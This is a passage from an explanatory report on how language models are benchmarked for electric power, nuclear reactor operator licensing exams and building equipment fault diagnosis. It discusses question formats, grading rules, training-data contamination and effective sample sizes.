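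The true-or-false statements were too easy to separate the models, which all scored 94 or 95 per cent. On multiple choice, the original model scored 73 per cent, the fully trained version 86 and the LoRA version 89. Human experts rated the factual and technical quality of the open-ended answers out of 10. The original averaged 3.8, the fully trained version 4.8 and the LoRA version 4.0, though the LoRA version's gain could be due to chance. A company that chose by multiple-choice scores alone would have picked the LoRA version, even though experts rated its open-ended answers little better than the original's.

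The raters also found that training improved the clarity of the writing more than its accuracy. The fully trained version gained 1.9 points for communication and 0.9 for factual and technical quality. In one answer, it put the world's energy consumption in 2022 at roughly 5.6 trillion terawatt-hours, more than ten million times too high. It could not have made this error on a multiple-choice question with four plausible figures.

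In *IndustrialKnowEval*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) come closer to isolating the effect of format. Their benchmark has 43,282 questions from seven industrial sectors, including electric power, at four levels: memory, comprehension, reasoning and engineering application. The format normally changes with the level, so comparing levels would also mean comparing formats. To separate the two, they drew two random samples of 350 questions per level. They put every question in one sample into single-choice form and every question in the other into open-ended form, and experts approved each conversion. The samples share no questions, but they come from the same pool, so neither should be much harder than the other.

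Two model judges, Qwen-Plus and GPT-6-sol, graded the open-ended answers in two ways. One rule gave partial credit on a scale of 1 to 10, where even an answer with a factual error could earn up to 5. The other gave credit only if the answer covered every key point in the reference answer and contradicted none of them. The average scores for the first three levels, over 12 models for single choice and up to 10 for open-ended answers, were:

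| Format and grading | Memory | Comprehension | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single choice | 74.0% | 80.5% | 69.5% |
| Open-ended, partial credit, Qwen-Plus as judge | 48.2% | 56.1% | 52.2% |
| Open-ended, partial credit, GPT-6-sol as judge | 52.0% | 57.2% | 52.5% |
| Open-ended, all or nothing, Qwen-Plus as judge | 21.9% | 14.0% | 5.9% |
| Open-ended, all or nothing, GPT-6-sol as judge | 35.6% | 28.7% | 14.1% |

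With partial credit, scores fall by 17 to 26 points, not far from the 27 that EPRI found. The industries and models differ, so the match may be partly luck. Still, it suggests that a fall of EPRI's size could occur without any change in content. Under the all-or-nothing rule, scores fall by 38 to 67 points, depending on the level and the judge. Qwen-Plus gave 195 of its own application-level answers at least 8 out of 10, then marked 132 of them wrong under the all-or-nothing rule.

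The right grading rule, and so the size of the fall, depends on the task. A switching sequence with one step missing may be worse than no sequence, which is a reason to grade it strictly. An explanation of how batteries help a grid that depends on wind can still be useful if it leaves something out.

When a multiple-choice question has several correct options, the score depends on how partly correct answers are counted. On the full set of reasoning questions, the 18 models that Wang and colleagues tested averaged 51 per cent when an answer counted only if it matched the exact set of correct options. The same answers averaged 85 per cent under a measure that gives credit for individual options. Multiple choice can also become too easy. When Wang and colleagues turned a sample of the application questions into single-choice form, GPT-5, a 2025 model, got 98.9 per cent of them right, which leaves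 little room to measure improvement in newer models.

### Letting a model draft the questions

EPRI's 94 experts produced about 22 questions each. Wang and colleagues had 22 people, seven company specialists and fifteen researchers, and their benchmark has nearly 2,000 questions per person. The number is so much higher because Qwen-Plus drafted the questions, while the people mainly designed its instructions and reviewed its output.

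Zhou, Zhao and colleagues (2024) built an earlier benchmark, *ElecBench*. They used GPT-4 and undergraduates with a background in power systems to prepare questions from papers, regulations, textbooks and existing public tests. They also generated simulated data for three jobs: dispatch (balancing supply and demand), monitoring, and black start (restarting a grid after a blackout). Two copies of GPT-4 graded most of the written answers, and a person settled large disagreements. GPT-4 was also one of the models tested.

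*ElecBench* includes a consistency test that is still useful, although the models it evaluated are outdated. Zhou and colleagues asked some questions twice, with changes that should not affect the answer. One question asks whether a generator supplying a load of 200 MVA at a power factor of 0.9 has a real power output of 160 MW. (It is 180 MW, since real power is the product of the two.) The second version gives the same quantities in volt-amperes and joules per second. GPT-4 got both right, but over the whole monitoring category it scored only 6.2 out of 10 for consistency, against 8.9 for logic. Consistency matters because an operator may describe the same fault differently at different times.

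Other *ElecBench* questions have little to do with running a grid. One asks which city first had an electrically lit centre (Wabash, Indiana). Dispatchers don't need to know this to do their job, so including it in the measure of factual accuracy makes the score harder to interpret.

Wang and colleagues started with 12,151 texts from standards, research papers and textbooks, and had Qwen-Plus write four questions from each, one per level. Automated checks removed 3,100 of the 48,604 drafts. Reviewers removed another 2,222, 745 of them because nobody could have answered them without the source document. This would rule out a question such as one about the measured efficiency of a particular prototype at 85 per cent load.

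Some unfair questions seem to remain. One asks which factors a "TOPSIS analysis" (a method of ranking options) identified as key threats to the safety of underground mines. Fourteen of the 18 models got it wrong. Wang and colleagues note that the exact answer depends on the result of one assessment, which seems like a reason to remove the question. Another question asks for the number of a Chinese standard on battery metadata. An engineer would look that up, so a wrong guess shows only that the model should have looked it up too. Models may also do better on questions written by a related model, and this bias needs separate checks.

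Of the 43,282 questions, 6,872 concern electric power, and all 18 models did better on these than on any other sector's. GPT-6-sol scored 87.6 per cent on them and GPT-5 scored 84.0. These high scores may partly reflect the mix of questions, so they don't show that power is the safest sector in which to use a language model. Only 8 per cent of the memory questions about power require a specific number, the hardest type for models at that level, compared with 43 per cent in metallurgy, the lowest-scoring sector. When Wang and colleagues corrected for the mix of questions, metallurgy's disadvantage on the choice questions shrank by about 40 per cent.

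The same results give some idea of how quickly EPRI's first round went out of date. Across all sectors, GPT-6-sol answered 85.1 per cent of the choice questions correctly, and GPT-5 answered 74.6 per cent. Both ran with little or no extended reasoning, so they might score higher with more.

### From knowing to operating

A recall question can test whether a model knows that acetylene in a transformer's oil is a sign of electrical arcing. A model needs this knowledge to give early warning of faults, but the question doesn't test whether it would notice a slow rise in acetylene in live data, or how many healthy transformers it would wrongly flag.

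For monitoring, a question's category label can be misleading about what the question tests. The fault diagnosis category of *IndustrialKnowEval* includes an aerospace item that asks how to find the cause of a pressure drop in a spacecraft's pipes when no sensor measures leaks directly. The reference answer describes how to use the system's layout and the other measurements to rule out branches until one section remains. The item contains no readings, and the answer doesn't identify a particular pipe. A model could earn full marks on this item and still fail the water-tank item in the previous section, which requires arithmetic on specific readings.

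Planning questions have a similar limit. A model may be able to state the N-1 rule and explain why planners add a third line, which is useful to an engineer who wants a second opinion on a report. But it has to run the study to apply the rule to a real network.

Low scores can be more informative than high ones, since a model that misunderstands a rule is unlikely to apply it well. But a model that scores low from memory might still do well if it can consult the right manual. EPRI's second phase tested models with web search, which is a poor substitute for a utility's own procedures and drawings. The models in *IndustrialKnowEval* had no documents or tools.

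In keeping with these limits, the EPRI Journal recommends that utilities begin with tasks such as drafting and summarizing, where mistakes are easy to see and do little damage, and that engineers review anything that affects safety, reliability or compliance. EPRI also plans pilots with member utilities to measure how assistants perform in daily work.

Wang and colleagues suggest bringing written tests closer to power-sector work by having specialists turn anonymised work orders, fault reports and alarm sequences into cases that unfold over several exchanges. The scoring would include whether the model asks for missing information.

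## Licensing examinations taken by models

Licensing examinations, unlike EPRI's summaries, come with human scores for comparison and a passing standard set by a regulator. In *Multimodal Language Models Benchmarked Against the NRC Reactor Operator Licensing Examination*, Hwang, Lee and Alam (2026) gave a language model fourteen exam papers from a test that prospective reactor operators in the United States once had to pass. After further training, the model passed eight of them.

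### Why use a licensing examination

The Generic Fundamentals Examination was the first in a series of tests for anyone who wanted to operate a US nuclear power reactor. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) ran it from 1989 and held the last sitting in September 2021. Each paper had 50 multiple-choice questions: 22 on components such as pumps and valves, 14 on reactor theory and 14 on thermodynamics. Candidates needed 80 per cent to pass, with no rounding up.

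Few benchmark authors check their questions as thoroughly as the NRC did. According to its *General Information* page on the examination, subject experts and specialists in test design reviewed every question before a sitting. Afterwards, candidates and people from the industry could object to questions, and the NRC settled all objections before issuing final grades. Wrong or ambiguous answer keys should therefore be rarer than in a benchmark drafted by a model.

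The human baseline is also unusually large. About 13,000 people took the examination, according to the NRC's *Generic Fundamentals Examinations for Reactor Operators*. Their average score was about 91 per cent, and about 96 per cent passed.

Still, a pass means less for a model than for a person. Human candidates also go through a long training programme, and the exam samples what they learned there, so those who pass probably know much of the rest. A model may have learned to answer this kind of question without learning anything else an operator needs.

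### Eight versions of one model

Hwang and colleagues tested Gemma 4 31B, an open-weight Google model with 31 billion parameters that can read images. Many utilities are not allowed to send plant documents to an outside company, and this model runs on a single workstation with no network connection. The study therefore tests whether a model that a utility could host can reach the pass mark, not whether the strongest models can.

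The test set consists of every paper from the March sittings of 2015 to 2021, seven for each of the two US reactor types, pressurised water and boiling water. The public copies mark three of the 700 questions as deleted, which leaves 697.

The researchers compared the untuned model with two versions tuned on 3,577 questions from the NRC's public question bank, each with a step-by-step explanation of the correct answer. Another model, Gemini 3 Flash, wrote the explanations using the correct answers and relevant handbook passages. For one tuned version, the researchers also put handbook passages before each training question so that the model would learn to use them.

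The model took the examination either without reference material or with four passages that a search program had picked from Department of Energy handbooks, which the NRC recommends to candidates. The program searched handbooks divided either into 1,000-character pieces or into whole sections.

| Training | Passages during the examination | All questions | Papers passed (of 14) | Text-only questions | Questions with figures |
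|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 51.94% | 0 | 47.2% | 71.3% |
| None | Fixed length | 62.27% | 0 | 62.2% | 62.5% |
| None | Whole sections | 64.56% | 0 | 62.9% | 71.3% |
| Questions and explanations | None | 75.61% | 4 | 78.1% | 65.4% |
| Questions and explanations | Fixed length | 79.77% | 8 | 82.5% | 68.4% |
| Questions and explanations | Whole sections | 77.62% | 5 | 79.7% | 69.1% |
| The same, with passages | Fixed length | 77.47% | 5 | 79.5% | 69.1% |
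| The same, with passages | Whole sections | 75.47% | 4 | 78.8% | 61.8% |

Most of the improvement came from training, which raised the score by almost 24 points without any passages. Passages added 10 to 13 points for the untuned model but only 2 to 4 for the tuned one, probably because it had already learned much of the handbooks' content from the bank questions.

Including passages in the training material lowered scores by about two points. Hwang and colleagues suspect a flaw in their procedure. Gemini wrote its explanations from one set of passages, but the model in training saw a different set, so it may have learned to assert facts that were not in the passages it was given. They have not yet tested this.

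The untuned model did better with whole sections, while the tuned versions did better with fixed-length passages. A utility that chose its search settings before training a model might therefore have to choose them again afterwards. But the researchers trained each version only once, so differences of two or three points could disappear if they repeated the training.

### Pass marks and average scores

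The best version averaged 79.77 per cent, just below the pass mark, but passed eight exam papers. Hwang and colleagues treat the number of passes as their main result because a human candidate's result depends on a single paper, not an average across years.

The relation between the two figures is a matter of probability. Suppose a model has a true accuracy of *p*, every question is equally hard, and a mistake on one question makes a mistake on the next no more likely. Its chance of getting at least 40 out of 50 is then

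P(pass) = Σ C(50, *k*) × *p*ᵏ × (1 − *p*)⁵⁰⁻ᵏ, summed over *k* = 40 to 50

where C(50, *k*) is the number of ways to choose which *k* questions the model gets right.

| True accuracy | Chance of passing a 50-question paper |
|---|---|
| 75% | 26% |
| 80% | 58% |
| 85% | 88% |
| 90% | 99% |

A model whose true accuracy is exactly at the pass mark therefore fails about four papers in ten. On the three papers with 49 scored questions, it still needs 40 correct answers, since 39 would be 79.6 per cent, and its chance of passing falls to 47 per cent. It should pass 7.8 of the fourteen papers on average, so this model's eight passes are about what one would expect at 80 per cent accuracy. They do not show that it has mastered those eight papers and not the other six. To pass a 50-question paper 95 times in 100, a model would need a true accuracy of about 87 per cent.

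The number of papers passed depended a lot on luck. The best version passed eight papers and failed six, but three of the passes had exactly the minimum of 40 correct answers, and two of the failures had 39. If one answer had been different on each of those five papers, it could have passed as few as five papers or as many as ten.

The two measures give different results for which reactor type the model knows better. It averaged 80.23 per cent on pressurised water questions and passed three of the seven papers. On boiling water questions, it averaged 79.31 per cent and passed five. The boiling water average is lower because the model scored 68 per cent on the March 2015 paper. Without that paper, the average would be 81.2 per cent. Hwang and colleagues reasonably take this as a warning against relying on averages. But the difference between three passes and five is also small enough to be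 chance, so neither measure shows that the model knows one reactor type better.

The March 2015 paper may have covered something missing from the training questions. The best tuned version scored 11.3 points below its boiling water average on that paper, while the untuned model scored only 3.7 points below its own. A paper that was simply hard should have lowered the untuned model's score by more than that. This evidence is weak, because the margin of error on a single paper is about 11 points, but the comparison takes no extra work and would be worth making in other benchmarks.

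Choosing the best of several versions also makes the result look better. The five tuned combinations passed 4, 8, 5, 5 and 4 papers, an average of 5.2. A utility that copied the best-scoring combination might get closer to five passes than eight.

### Questions with figures

Of the 697 questions, 136 come with a figure such as a piping diagram. Without passages, the model scored 24 points higher on these than on text-only questions before training, but almost 13 points lower after training.

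Training does not appear to have damaged the model's ability to read diagrams. Correct answers rose from 265 to 438 out of 561 on text-only questions and fell from 97 to 89 out of 136 on questions with figures, a drop within the margin of error. Nearly all of the reversal comes from the improvement on text. Hwang and colleagues also left the image-processing part of the model unchanged during training, so it converted each figure into the same internal data before and after.

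The model may have learned facts and methods in training that help with text but not with finding a valve on a diagram. The results can't establish this, because the questions with figures also differ from the others in subject. About 30 per cent of the questions on components have a figure, compared with 6 per cent of those on reactor theory, so part of the gap may be due to subject. Replacing the 136 figures with written descriptions and running the test again would help to separate the two explanations.

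The untuned model's 47 per cent on plain text is harder to explain, since the same model scored 71 per cent when it also had to interpret a figure. The scoring program may be partly responsible. It looks for a phrase like "the correct answer is" and, if there isn't one, takes the last option letter in brackets near the end of the response. It found a letter in almost every response, but it could have picked the wrong one when the model discussed all four options at length. All the training explanations ended with the phrase that the program looks for, so training would have removed this source of error. Some of the 24-point gain would then reflect clearer formatting rather than better engineering. Reading a sample of the untuned model's responses would show whether this happened.

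### Questions from a public bank

For each examination, the NRC took 40 questions word for word from its question bank, modified five others and wrote five new ones. Anyone can download the bank, which includes the answers. A model trained on all of it would already have seen most of the questions on each examination.

Hwang and colleagues therefore removed every bank question that matched an examination question, ignoring punctuation and capitalization. This removed 711 of the bank's 4,289 questions, but it did not remove modified versions. For example, if an examination question asked what happens to the flow when a pump's speed doubles, a bank question about halving the speed would have stayed in the training set.

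To see how much this mattered, the researchers took the 124 scored examination questions that had no exact match in the bank, searched the training set for similar questions, and found a fairly close match for 93 of them. With those 93 excluded, the best version's score hardly changed, at 79.80 per cent, and it passed nine papers instead of eight.

But the search did not cover the other 573 questions. The bank contains questions from past examinations, including some that the NRC made by modifying older ones. A question could therefore have both an exact copy and a modified version in the bank, and removing the copy would leave the modified version in the training data. A similarity search on all 697 questions would show how often this happened. Google's original training data may also have included the public papers, although the untuned model's low score suggests it could recall few of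 the answers.

Human candidates benefit from the bank as well, since the NRC lets them study it. From 2001, the agency recorded how people scored on each kind of question:

| Kind of question | Average human score |
|---|---|
| Taken directly from the bank | 94–95% |
| Modified from a bank question | Mid-to-high 80s |
| New | Low-to-mid 70s |

New questions may be harder in themselves, but a drop of about twenty points suggests that familiarity helped the human candidates a great deal. Because the researchers had removed the exact copies, the tuned model faced only new or modified questions. Its score of 80 per cent lies between the human averages for those two kinds, so it is closer to human performance than the overall human average of 91 suggests. A candidate with a true accuracy of 73 per cent would usually fail a test of 50 new questions.

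### The rest of the licence

The Generic Fundamentals Examination has no questions on emergency operating procedures, a particular site's rules or its technical specifications (the operating limits attached to a plant's licence). Human candidates who passed it then had to take a written paper about their own plant. Since March 2022 that paper has covered the fundamentals too. It has 75 multiple-choice questions, again with a pass mark of 80 per cent. Under the NRC's *Licensing Process for Operators*, the resulting licence is valid only at that plant.

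Candidates must also pass an operating test. The NRC's *Operator Licensing Examination Standards for Power Reactors* divides it into a walkthrough and a simulator test. In the walkthrough, a candidate performs 15 tasks alone with an examiner and must complete at least 12 satisfactorily. One task might be to start a diesel generator, connect it to the grid and bring it to a stated load. In four to six of the tasks, the normal method fails or does not apply. The instructions must not reveal this, so the candidate has to recognise it and find the right alternative in the procedures.

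Some tasks take place beside real equipment that the candidate may not touch. To get credit for closing a valve, the candidate has to describe turning the wheel clockwise and watching the stem move inwards until it resists. Saying "the valve is closed" earns no credit. A language model could probably produce that description from text alone, so even this part of the test would need changes before it could show what a model can do.

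In the simulator test, up to three candidates run a simulated control room together through two or three scenarios of 60 to 90 minutes each. They first get a shift briefing and five to ten minutes to look around, much like the preparation Bainbridge described. Operators can do little about sudden faults except watch, so the NRC advises scenario writers to include gradual ones, such as a small leak in a steam generator tube, which test whether candidates notice early signs of trouble.

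Examiners also score the simulator test differently from the Generic Fundamentals Examination, in which every wrong answer loses one mark. On most aspects of performance in the simulator test, a candidate starts with three points. Examiners deduct one point for an ordinary error, two for a significant error, and all three for failing a critical task, which is an action that matters to the safety of the plant or the public. A candidate who fails more than one critical task fails the whole simulator test.

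Examiners grade a candidate's error as though nobody had caught it, even if a colleague did. The same rule would be useful for testing AI assistants, since companies often argue that an operator will catch the assistant's mistakes. Grading the assistant's advice as if the operator had followed it would show how much depends on the operator catching those mistakes.

The NRC's guidance on critical tasks is also relevant to benchmark authors. In it, the NRC rejects the standard "start the pump if pressure falls below 1,400 psi" because a candidate could wait until pressure reached zero and still comply. A good standard also specifies the point at which it is too late to act.

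| Stage | What a reactor operator candidate does | Requirement | What the model did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generic fundamentals (until 2022) | Answers 50 questions | 80% | Took 14 papers, passed 8 |
| Written paper for one plant | Answers 75 questions | 80% | Not attempted |
| Walkthrough | Performs 15 tasks | 12 satisfactory, including at least 2 of the 4 administrative ones | Not attempted |
| Simulator test | Works in a team through two or three scenarios | Adequate grade in each area, at most one failed critical task | Not attempted |

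Hwang and colleagues recommend using such a model only to look up references and check an operator's reasoning, with the licensed operator making the decisions. They note that even the best version got one question in five wrong. Tests that connect a model to a plant simulator come closer to the later stages of licensing.

### Other models and other operators

No current frontier model appears to have a published score on the Generic Fundamentals Examination. The study does not provide one for Gemini 3 Flash either, because that model was given the correct answers before it wrote its explanations. GPT-6-sol's high score on the power questions in *IndustrialKnowEval* suggests a frontier model might well pass most of the exam papers. But the papers have been public for years, so a high score could partly reflect recall.

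NERC runs a certification examination for grid operators, but there appears to be no published test of a language model on its questions. EPRI's benchmark covers some of the same material but has no pass mark. Behr describes the results of GPT-5 and Gemini as B-minus grades, which don't correspond to any standard for running a grid. Certification examinations for water operators could similarly be used to test models on water system tasks.

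Latitude Media reports that Atomic Canyon, a startup, is working with Idaho National Laboratory on tests of how well AI systems help to design and operate nuclear plants. The partners plan to release the tests publicly, which will make them easy to use but also to train on. A certification body could reduce that risk by giving a model a new exam on the same day as its human candidates, before the questions are published.

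## Questions generated from engineers' fault rules

Engineers who look after large buildings have already written down some of their knowledge as fault rules. *DiagnosticIQ* (De Silva, Patel and colleagues, 2026) turned 118 of these rules into 6,690 multiple-choice questions about what a technician should check after an alarm.

### Where the rules came from

The rules come from the Smarter Buildings programme, which began in 2011 with 18 rules for three kinds of equipment. Most of these concerned air handlers, the units that heat, cool and circulate a building's air. Over seven years of use and eleven major updates, the set grew to 118 rules for 16 kinds of equipment, including boilers, chillers, pumps and backup power supplies. Ten specialists contributed, and a committee of two to eight people met every two weeks to refine the logic. Coding a new rule took about half an hour, but testing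 it and writing the advice for technicians took much longer. Few benchmark authors could get this much expert time, but the programme had already done the work for other reasons.

Each rule has a set of conditions, the length of time they must hold, and a list of possible causes or things to check. In one example, a chiller is switched off but has drawn more than 5 kilowatts for three hours. One possible cause is its oil heater, which can run while the chiller is idle.

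### From a rule to a question

The following rule is invented but has the same form. An air handler has a heating valve and a preheat valve. The engineers want an alarm if the unit is heating in hot weather, so they define three conditions:

- c1: the heating valve is more than 10 per cent open
- c2: the preheat valve is more than 10 per cent open
- c3: the outside air is above 80°F

The alarm sounds when (c1 or c2) and c3 has held for two hours. The engineers list three causes: a valve stuck open, a faulty room thermostat and an overridden heating schedule.

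The software parses the rule into its conditions and the logic that joins them. It then finds every combination of conditions that is enough to set off the alarm. Here there are two, (c1 and c3) and (c2 and c3). Each becomes a separate scenario, just as a technician would see only the combination that had occurred.

Next, the software takes one of the listed causes as the correct option. For the wrong options, it compares the text of all the rules and draws causes from the 25 least similar ones. Finally, it adds a description of the equipment and one of ten wordings of the question. A finished question might look like this:

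| Part | Content |
|---|---|
| Equipment | Air handler: heats, cools and circulates a building's air |
| Conditions | Heating valve more than 10% open; outside air above 80°F; both for 2 hours |
| Question | What is the most likely cause? |
| Options | A. Cooling tower needs cleaning; B. Heating valve stuck open; C. Backup battery failing; D. Lighting schedule overwritten |
| Answer key | B |

Two scenarios and three causes give six pairs, and the software can combine each pair with several sets of wrong options. The 118 rules produce an average of 57 questions each. About 77 per cent are selection questions like this one. The rest are elimination questions, where the correct answer is the action that does not fit the conditions.

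Drawing wrong options from dissimilar rules makes it unlikely that one is accidentally right, but it can make them easy to dismiss. A published question about a pump offers an overwritten lighting schedule as a possible cause. Another lists "Belts are loose or broken" and "Broken Belt" as separate options. Anyone who knows that only one option is correct can probably rule out both without knowing anything about air handlers. De Silva and colleagues describe the questions as expert-validated, but the belt question suggests that nobody read every assembled question closely.

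### Results for 29 models

De Silva and colleagues tested 29 language models and a few simple programs that pick the option closest in wording to the question. They also made a harder version, DiagnosticIQ Pro, with ten options instead of four.

| Model | Four options | Ten options |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 73.6% | 59.8% |
| GPT-5.4 | 73.3% | 59.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 72.7% | 57.7% |
| Qwen3.6-35B (open-weight) | 69.9% | 55.6% |
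| o1 | 65.4% | 24.8% |
| Best word-matching program | 52.7% | 38.9% |

The makers of the leading models have since released stronger ones. The scores give each of the 16 kinds of equipment equal weight, to keep air handlers, with 58 per cent of the questions, from dominating. But four kinds have only one rule each, so four of the 118 rules determine a quarter of the score.

Claude Opus 4.6's accuracy fell by 13.8 points when questions had ten options. It fell from 77.4 to 54.4 per cent on selection questions, but only from 78.9 to 73.4 per cent on elimination questions. With more options, a blind guess is less likely to be right, and the extra options in selection questions come from similar rules, so they are harder to rule out.

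Errors in the answer key may explain some of the loss. The software excludes other causes listed for the same rule, but it could miss one that is worded differently elsewhere, as with the two belt options. A cause from a similar rule may also be a reasonable diagnosis that the committee did not think to list.

The best word-matching program beat 14 of the 29 models on the ten-option version, so language models might also succeed by matching words. To check, De Silva and colleagues used a placeholder to replace words that appeared in the conditions and in exactly one option. This affected 60 per cent of the questions. The four leading models lost 2.1 points on average, while their scores on the unaffected questions hardly changed. Shared words therefore explain little of the leaders' success. The control does not remove associations between different words, such as "heating" and "boiler",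 and it doesn't test whether a model checks the values in the conditions.

### What happens when the conditions are reversed

Another version, DiagnosticIQ Aug, tests whether models check those values. It reverses every comparison, so "more than" becomes "less than", and adds "None of the above" as an option. In the invented example, the heating valve is now less than 10 per cent open and the outside air is below 80°F. These conditions are normal on a mild day and need no repair, so "None of the above" is correct.

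| Model | Accuracy on the original questions | Chose the original answer after reversal | Chose "None of the above" | Chose another option |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 77.8% | 63.4% | 20.7% | 15.8% |
| Mistral Medium | 61.4% | 50.2% | 15.5% | 34.3% |
| Mistral Small | 60.2% | 48.8% | 16.6% | 34.6% |

The accuracy figures here count every question equally, so Claude's figure is higher than in the previous table. When De Silva and colleagues extended the test to eight models, no model chose "None of the above" more than 24 per cent of the time.

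They suggest that more capable models may be more confidently wrong on this test, because Claude chose the original answer most often after the reversal. But Claude also answered more of the original questions correctly. All three models chose the original answer about 81 or 82 per cent as often after the reversal as before it, so on this rough comparison they were about equally insensitive to the change.

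This matters more for safety than the main scores do. In the ordinary questions, the readings always match the rule, so a model can do well by recognising the equipment and the kinds of sensor without checking whether a value is too high or too low. In operation, the direction of the deviation often determines what to do. High-level and low-level alarms on a water tank may involve the same sensor and pumps but call for opposite responses. A model that finds faults in healthy readings would also lead technicians to take apart working equipment.

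The 63 per cent probably overstates how often Claude ignores the conditions, because models also tend to avoid "None of the above" for other reasons. Kim and Jung (2026), in *Penalty-Framed No-Valid-Option MCQA*, removed the correct option from mathematics questions and told models to abstain if no valid option remained. GPT-5 still chose a wrong option on 10.2 per cent of the problems it had previously solved in every run, and Claude Sonnet 5 on 19.4 per cent. GPT-5-mini did so on 12.8 per cent with that instruction, but on 23.5 per cent when the prompt mentioned only a penalty for wrong answers.

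Plausible wrong options make the problem worse. In *When Multiple Choices Are Correct* (2026), models chose a correct "none of the above" for 93 to 100 per cent of lists with random wrong options, but for only 7 to 37 per cent of lists with plausible wrong options from a set of legal cases. The original answer in a reversed question is likely to look plausible too, since it fits the equipment and the sensors.

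A control would help to separate the two explanations. The researchers could keep the original conditions, delete the correct cause and add "None of the above" as an option. If Claude chose that option 80 per cent of the time in the control but only 21 per cent after a reversal, the problem would be how it reads the conditions. Similar rates in both tests would suggest that the problem is the answer format.

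Reversal can also produce strange questions. One published air-handler question has outside air below the temperature setpoint but above 37°F. Reversing both comparisons puts the air above the setpoint but below 37°F, which is impossible at any ordinary setpoint. A technician might reasonably suspect a sensor or the controls, so "None of the above" would not be clearly right. Elimination questions are also unsuitable for this test, because an action unrelated to the original alarm is probably unrelated to the reversed conditions too. De Silva and colleagues checked the reversed set by hand, which may have removed some of these problems.

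Changes that should not matter also affected the models' answers. When the researchers reworded the ten-option questions and shuffled and relabelled the options, no model answered more than 51.5 per cent of the questions correctly in both the original and altered versions. *FailureSensorIQ*, a related benchmark on sensors and equipment failures, found a similar weakness.

### Why thousands of questions count as a few hundred

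Questions from the same rule are not independent. A model that has learned the pattern of a rule will tend to get most of its questions right, so the fortieth question adds little information to the first thirty-nine. Statisticians estimate how many independent questions would give the same precision. This is the effective sample size:

effective sample size = *n* / (1 + (*m* − 1) × *ρ*)

Here *n* is the number of questions, *m* is the average number from each source, and *ρ* measures how strongly results from the same source are correlated. If *ρ* is 0, every question counts in full. If it is 1, a model gets either all of a source's questions right or all of them wrong, so each source counts as one question. Even a weak correlation matters. In an example from *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026), with 25 prompts from each template and a *ρ* of 0.1, 1,000 prompts would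 count as about 290 independent ones.

De Silva and colleagues apply the formula to the 5,180 selection questions, about 44 per rule. They estimate *ρ* at 0.896, which gives

5,180 / (1 + 43 × 0.896) ≈ 131

The elimination questions come from the same 118 rules, so including them would hardly change the result. By this estimate, all 6,690 questions together carry about as much statistical weight as 130 independent ones.

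That estimate is probably too low. A *ρ* of 0.896 implies that models nearly always get a rule's questions all right or all wrong, but this happened in only 7.3 per cent of the combinations of model and rule. The researchers also calculated margins of error directly from the accuracy on each rule, and these were 3.2 times as wide as the usual margins. Because a margin shrinks with the square root of the sample size, this is equivalent to having about a tenth as many questions, or roughly 500. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, found a similar effect in a reading test with many questions about each passage, where the correct standard error was about three times the naive one.

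The leading models are too close to separate with either estimate. Claude Opus 4.6 averaged 75.9 per cent across the rules in the selection questions (95 per cent confidence interval 72.0 to 79.7), and GPT-5.4 averaged 73.8 per cent. A rule-by-rule comparison of the top two models gave a p-value of 0.51, so two equally good models would show a gap at least this large about half the time.

Results for individual kinds of equipment are even less certain. *GYROval* (2026) cites about 50 independent groups as the minimum usually needed for the standard correction to work well. The 55 air-handler rules just meet that minimum, but no other kind of equipment has more than 11. Claude's low score on pump questions with ten options is based on five rules, and might be due as much to those particular rules as to pumps in general.

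The correction matters to anyone who wants to predict how a model will perform on other rules, but less to a building owner who uses exactly these 118. A utility with 30 fault rules could generate 5,000 questions from them, but it would learn more about how a model handles unfamiliar faults by writing 30 new rules.

### Nine practitioners and the answer key

For a human baseline, nine engineering practitioners answered 40 selection questions without reference material. They averaged 45.0 per cent, and their scores ranged from 25.0, the same as guessing, to 67.5. On the same questions, the 29 models averaged 56.0 per cent and the best reached 80. With only 40 questions, no model did significantly better than the best person.

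De Silva and colleagues conclude that the questions require specialist knowledge beyond ordinary working experience. None of the nine held fault-detection credentials like those of the rule writers. The four who reported experience with air handlers or chillers averaged 41.9 per cent, slightly below the whole group. The models' results also give some support to this conclusion. Everyone in the group missed the same 12 questions, but at least 25 of the 29 models chose the key's answer on four of them. This suggests that the committee's answers to those four agree with published engineering knowledge, although the models may also have recognised vocabulary from the conditions.

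But low human scores could also mean that some answers reflect one committee's habits. The rule writers had labelled all 12 of those questions entry-level. If nine people guess blindly among four options, the chance that all of them are wrong is 0.75⁹, or 7.5 per cent, so guessing would produce about three such questions out of 40. Twelve is too many for guessing, so people were drawn to particular wrong options. Any two practitioners gave the same answer 55.4 per cent of the time on average, which is more often than they agreed with the answer key. Either a shared misconception or a key that other competent engineers would dispute could explain this.

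The published examples make the second explanation plausible for at least some questions. One correct answer is "Larger AHU problem" (AHU stands for air handling unit), which doesn't identify a specific fault. Another question describes a pump whose motor speed stays constant although the pressure is well off its target, and the correct answer is that the pressure sensors need calibration, repair or replacement. An expert rated a model's explanation of this answer 2 out of 10. The expert thought the rule was meant to detect a motor drive that should have been changing speed but was not, perhaps because someone had left it in manual mode. None of the four options mentions this. The committee may have listed the sensors as one of several causes, but a practitioner who made the expert's diagnosis would have had to guess.

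Both explanations are probably true of different questions. Testing certified specialists from outside the committee on the same 40 questions could show how common each problem is. If they scored 90 per cent, the key would look sound and the practitioners would have lacked the knowledge. If they agreed with one another but not with the key, the key would need revision. Repair records would be better evidence, because they show what technicians found when they opened the machine.

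### What the rules contain and where they apply

Fault rules record practical knowledge about which combinations of readings deserve attention, how long they must last, and what usually causes them. Some of this knowledge comes from physics. NIST (2006) describes a separate set of air-handler rules that engineers derived from mass and energy balances, using only sensor data that buildings commonly have. Relying on common sensors makes the rules easy to install but limits what they can detect. *Results from Simulation and Laboratory Testing* (Milesi-Ferretti, Schein and colleagues, 2003) found that some faults went undetected because the control system compensated for them or because the building lacked the necessary sensor.

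The questions leave out most of what interviewers using the critical decision method try to learn. The rule has already picked out the relevant readings, and a list of causes does not show which one to check first, what a check would cost, or when to leave the equipment alone. A technician would also want to know what happened last time. For this reason, the deployed IBM tool described in *Evidence-Driven Reasoning for Industrial Maintenance Using Heterogeneous Data* (O'Donncha, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) combines sensor data with work orders and records of past failures. DiagnosticIQ questions include no maintenance history, so they mainly test diagnosis, which is one part of monitoring. They offer little evidence about early warning, because the conditions they describe have usually already lasted for hours.

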